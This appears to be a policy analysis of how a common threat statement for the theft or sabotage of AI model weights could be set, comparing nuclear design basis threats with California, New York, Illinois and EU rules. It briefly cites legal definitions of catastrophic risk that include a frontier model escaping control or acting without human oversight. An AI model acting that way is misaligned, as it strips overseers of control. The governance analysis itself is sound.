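The companies that share an AI data centre may each prepare for a different attacker. In the nuclear industry, the state prevents this by writing one threat statement for all the operators it covers. A government could try the same with AI facilities, but the nuclear arrangement relies on conditions that AI developers and data centres only partly meet.

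### What the nuclear arrangement relies on

The IAEA asks states to define everyone's role before threat assessment begins. The state chooses a lead authority, assigns roles to the other agencies and supervises them all. The lead authority needs access to secret intelligence, operators whose staff can be trusted with it, and agreement on which outcome to prevent. The state then needs inspectors and legal powers to make operators protect against the threats in the final statement.

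| Condition | Nuclear sites | AI developers | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| One responsible authority | The state names one | Separate agencies in each US state, none with a duty to describe attackers | Several companies share a site, and no regulator answers for all of it |
| Access to secret intelligence | Intelligence services help write the threat assessment | Governments have it, but no public process turns it into a threat statement | The same |
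| Cleared staff | Operators can hold protected threat information | Unclear whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help | Builders, contractors and suppliers would need some of the information too |
| Agreed unacceptable outcome | The state defines unacceptable radiological consequences | Partly: three US states define "catastrophic risk" | Largely missing: the definition leaves out damage to the site itself |
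| Inspection | Inspectors and force-on-force exercises | Government tests of models; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Mostly voluntary audits against general standards |
| Power to order changes | Licence conditions and orders | Mostly fines for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework | Mostly customers' contracts |

Intelligence should be the easiest condition to transfer, because the agencies that follow foreign spies and criminal gangs already exist. Finding an authority may also be easier than it looks, because a body can maintain a design basis threat (DBT) without licensing the facilities that use it. The Interagency Security Committee does this for American federal buildings, where a committee of each building's tenants decides which risks to accept. The comparison is imperfect, because tenants who accept a risk bear much of the loss themselves, while the loss from stolen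 model weights could fall mainly on the public.

The three state definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical. They cover an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An authority could start from these definitions and ask which thieves could cause such an incident, as nuclear officials do when they screen adversaries.

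The definition works less well for data centres. Destroying a $2 billion site would pass the damage threshold but would not count, because no model would have caused the harm. A state's theft of weights would not count either if its only aim was to catch up commercially. A government would have to decide how much lost computing capacity is unacceptable before anyone could write a design basis threat for sabotage of AI sites.

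Uncertainty about the attackers is not a good reason to delay setting a common threat model. The IAEA advises states to consider a DBT even for lower-consequence sites if the threat assessment shows a highly capable adversary whose intention is unknown, or if the information is too poor to rely on. Both conditions fit AI developers fairly well, since RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether any defence could stop the strongest states. The IAEA wrote this advice for nuclear and other radioactive material, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

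Inspection of AI facilities is further from the nuclear model. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the American government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026. The tests examine what a model can do, but not whether a night-shift technician could copy it.

### What the law already requires

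California, New York and Illinois regulate "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording doesn't specify how skilled or well funded those parties might be, so a developer could comply by accurately describing defences that would stop only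 amateurs.

SB 53 also requires the framework to describe any criteria that trigger an update. The developer chooses these criteria, and no official has to approve the framework or changes to it. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its insider standard in May 2025, since the company published its reasons. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

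California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. This keeps the list of regulated companies current, but the law gives no agency the same duty for the list of attackers. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and called it "foundational but limited".

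New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text (New York State Senate, 2026, bill 8828) has almost the same rules on frameworks, yearly reviews and justified changes. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend updates to the law. The office can also make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that power extends to security, New York could specify which attackers developers must plan for without passing another law.

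The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to have a framework and have it audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. California and New York do not require independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

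An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks. The auditor should therefore notice a missed yearly review but doesn't have to assess whether the company planned for the right attackers. Nuclear inspectors don't assess this either when they compare a site with its approved plan, but a nuclear regulator has already tested that plan against a design basis threat (DBT).

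All three laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The laws count a theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers would usually not have to report that an intelligence service had quietly copied a model. The states' yearly summaries of incidents are therefore likely to omit the events that would best show that an assumption about attackers is wrong.

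Employees may notice a bad assumption before any auditor does. California and Illinois require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it a monthly update. New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's channel is for "specific and substantial" dangers, which may discourage someone who has only noticed that a threat model looks outdated.

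The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to regulating the threat model itself, because companies that sign it must name the attackers their security is meant to stop. Once a model is on the market, signatories reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate, which could include evidence of a stronger attacker. Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

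The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Under such an arrangement, an auditor could examine a company's threat model if the company asked. Amazon and Microsoft, which run many of the data centres where other companies' models are trained and used, did not sign.

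| Text | Who reviews | What, and how often | Does the duty reach the threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Its framework, every year | Only through a description of how it protects weights |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer | Its framework, every year | Only through a description of how it protects weights |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework duties from 2028) | The developer, then an independent auditor | Its framework, then its compliance, every year | Indirectly; the auditor sees unredacted documents |
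| EU Code of Practice | The developer that signs | Its framework, every 12 months or sooner | Yes; the developer must name the attackers |
| White House accord | The company and its outside auditor | Internal controls, with no enforceable interval | Only if the company includes it |

The most frequent reporting that the law requires in any of the three states covers risks from developers' internal use of their models, not theft. Large developers there must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. An agency that receives these summaries would know more about what a company's AI agents might do than about who might steal them.

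### Proposals for a common standard

IAPS has made the most detailed proposal for government action. It wants NIST's Computer Security Division to write the phased security standard for AI data centres. NIST would work with industry, the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The process would include both people with access to secret intelligence and people who know how data centres work.

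NIST does not license or inspect data centres, so the standard would have to be enforced in other ways. IAPS suggests that governments make meeting it a condition for buying computing services and for exporting equipment. Export conditions would matter most for data centres abroad, where American inspectors have no authority and where energy and permitting limits are pushing companies to build. Companies could also use the standard to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. These methods are weaker than a regulator's order, since a company can turn down a government contract.

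IAPS wants the government to share declassified intelligence about attackers in return for companies' reports of breaches and near misses. It suggests collecting the reports through the planned federal rule on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, or else through a voluntary scheme and conditions in government contracts. The reports would fill much of the gap left by the state definitions of an incident. But declassification takes time and may remove the details a planner needs most.

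The Foundation for American Innovation proposes the more modest step of building on NIST's existing controls. It found that developers and operators either treat AI sites like ordinary data centres or "improvise bespoke control sets". It also wants a common vocabulary for incidents such as stolen weights and poisoned training runs. Shared terms would let an authority compare reports from different companies, which it would have to do before using them to describe attackers.

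Technical standards of this kind, including NIST's own draft, can make weak sites safer soon, before officials agree about the attackers, but they can't establish whether the resulting protection is enough. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does start from a stated attacker, but it describes the most demanding case, and its writers have no power to decide which companies must meet it.

Two other options leave the government out of the decision. Each company could keep writing its own threat model. It could then change the threat model quickly and fit it to its own AI models, but this would not address the underspending that IAPS expects. Companies could also pool what they know about attacks, as many industries do. This would help them all recognise a change in the threat sooner, but each could still draw a different conclusion, as transmission owners can under the North American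 grid standard.

A common threat statement would also specify whom to prepare for. For example, it might list, for every site holding the most capable models, a maintenance technician with a clean record who works for a foreign intelligence service. The developer could then no longer assume that the cloud operator's criminal record checks were enough, and the operator could not say the problem was the developer's responsibility. Both would have to show how their combined measures would stop the technician.

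The nuclear guidance lets a government issue separate threat statements for theft, for sabotage, and for assets likely to face cyber-attacks. The same people should write the AI versions of the theft and sabotage statements, because keeping extra copies of a model protects against sabotage but gives a thief more to steal. A government could give the detailed statement to a developer's cleared security staff and turn it into fixed requirements for builders and contractors, who would then need no secret information. But the builders could not tell when the assumption behind a requirement had gone out of date.

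### Would a common statement hold companies back?

Critics of fixed rules fear that facilities will soon treat a minimum as a maximum. After the Department of Energy adopted a generally weaker assumed adversary in 2008, most of its sites stopped working towards the stronger 2005 version. An AI developer that now plans for criminals and terrorists might likewise see no reason to spend more if an official statement listed only those attackers.

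The design basis threat (DBT) for nuclear facilities deliberately limits which attackers an operator must defend against, because the state plans for stronger ones. No government has publicly accepted a similar duty to stop foreign intelligence services from copying a private company's model weights, and soldiers stationed nearby would not help against theft over a network. If a DBT for AI copied the nuclear limit without a matching commitment from the state, nobody would be responsible for defending against the strongest attackers.

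An authority could reduce this danger by calling the statement a minimum and requiring each developer to keep its own threat model too. Britain's nuclear regulator already expects operators to gather their own intelligence between revisions. Developers would still have a commercial reason to do no more than the minimum, so setting it below what leading companies already do would probably be worse than setting none.

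### Can outsiders criticise a secret statement?

In August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, according to Fortune's *Baffling* (2026). Only a select group of companies that might choose to take part would know the details. The framework covers the release of models, not the security of sites, but its handling suggests that officials might also keep a threat statement for AI secret.

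Secrecy is easier to justify for a threat statement, but it can delay outside criticism. GAO could point out flaws in the Department of Energy's 2003 design basis threat only after the department had issued it.

Part of a threat statement for AI facilities could safely be public. RAND has published five categories of attacker in some detail, and Anthropic has named the groups its security standard leaves out. An authority could therefore announce which category each kind of model must withstand and keep specific tools and tactics in a restricted annex, much as the NRC divides its design basis threat between public and protected documents. Researchers could object that the category for a kind of model was too low, but they could not check whether the annex described that category correctly. A body with security clearance outside the authority would have to check the annex, as GAO did for nuclear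 sites.

### Would regulators be too slow?

Strong evidence supports the worry about speed. The nuclear agencies sometimes took years to complete a revision, and AISI's measurements suggest that an entry on attackers' computer skills could become wrong within months of being confirmed in a yearly review.

Companies can move faster, but they can narrow a promise as quickly as they can strengthen it, as Anthropic's change to its insider standard showed.

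Entries in a threat model also change at different speeds. The entry for how many people might storm a building can probably stay the same for several years, while the entry on software tools may need checking whenever a major new AI model appears. An authority could put the slow-changing entries in a rule and the fast-changing ones in an annex that it can reissue without a public consultation.

Fast revision would still run into slow construction, so officials could give owners months to change network settings and years to change buildings.

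A regulator would also need experts, and companies competing for them offer much higher salaries. The IAEA says that a state that needs the level of assurance a DBT gives should provide the necessary resources. AISI's example suggests that a government body can hire enough specialists to measure attackers' abilities, though writing and enforcing requirements for dozens of sites is a larger job.

### Would the rules favour the largest firms?

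Large companies can spread the cost of guards, vetting and cleared staff over far more revenue than a start-up can. They are also more likely to be present when officials write the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the reaction after the White House met leading AI companies in August 2026 to discuss the vetting framework. If a threat statement reached only a few chosen firms, the others would have to guess which attackers their government customers expected them to withstand.

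Industry was divided over SB 53, so the bill was not simply a case of large firms writing rules to keep out small ones. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Three other business associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic already published a framework, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one.

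California spared small firms much of the burden by limiting most duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and have no duty to publish or review a framework, although it would have to report incidents. Its weights might be as dangerous as a large competitor's and much easier to steal. The California Legislature noted that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might then need to legislate again.

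Grading the requirements by what a model can do would avoid that opening. A small company with an ordinary model would have only basic duties, while any company whose model could help build a biological weapon would have to plan for strong attackers. Small firms could meet some of those duties by renting space in a data centre that already met the standard, but this would make them more dependent on the large cloud companies. If a small firm could not afford the required protection, the authority would have to either pay for it or tell the firm not to keep the weights.
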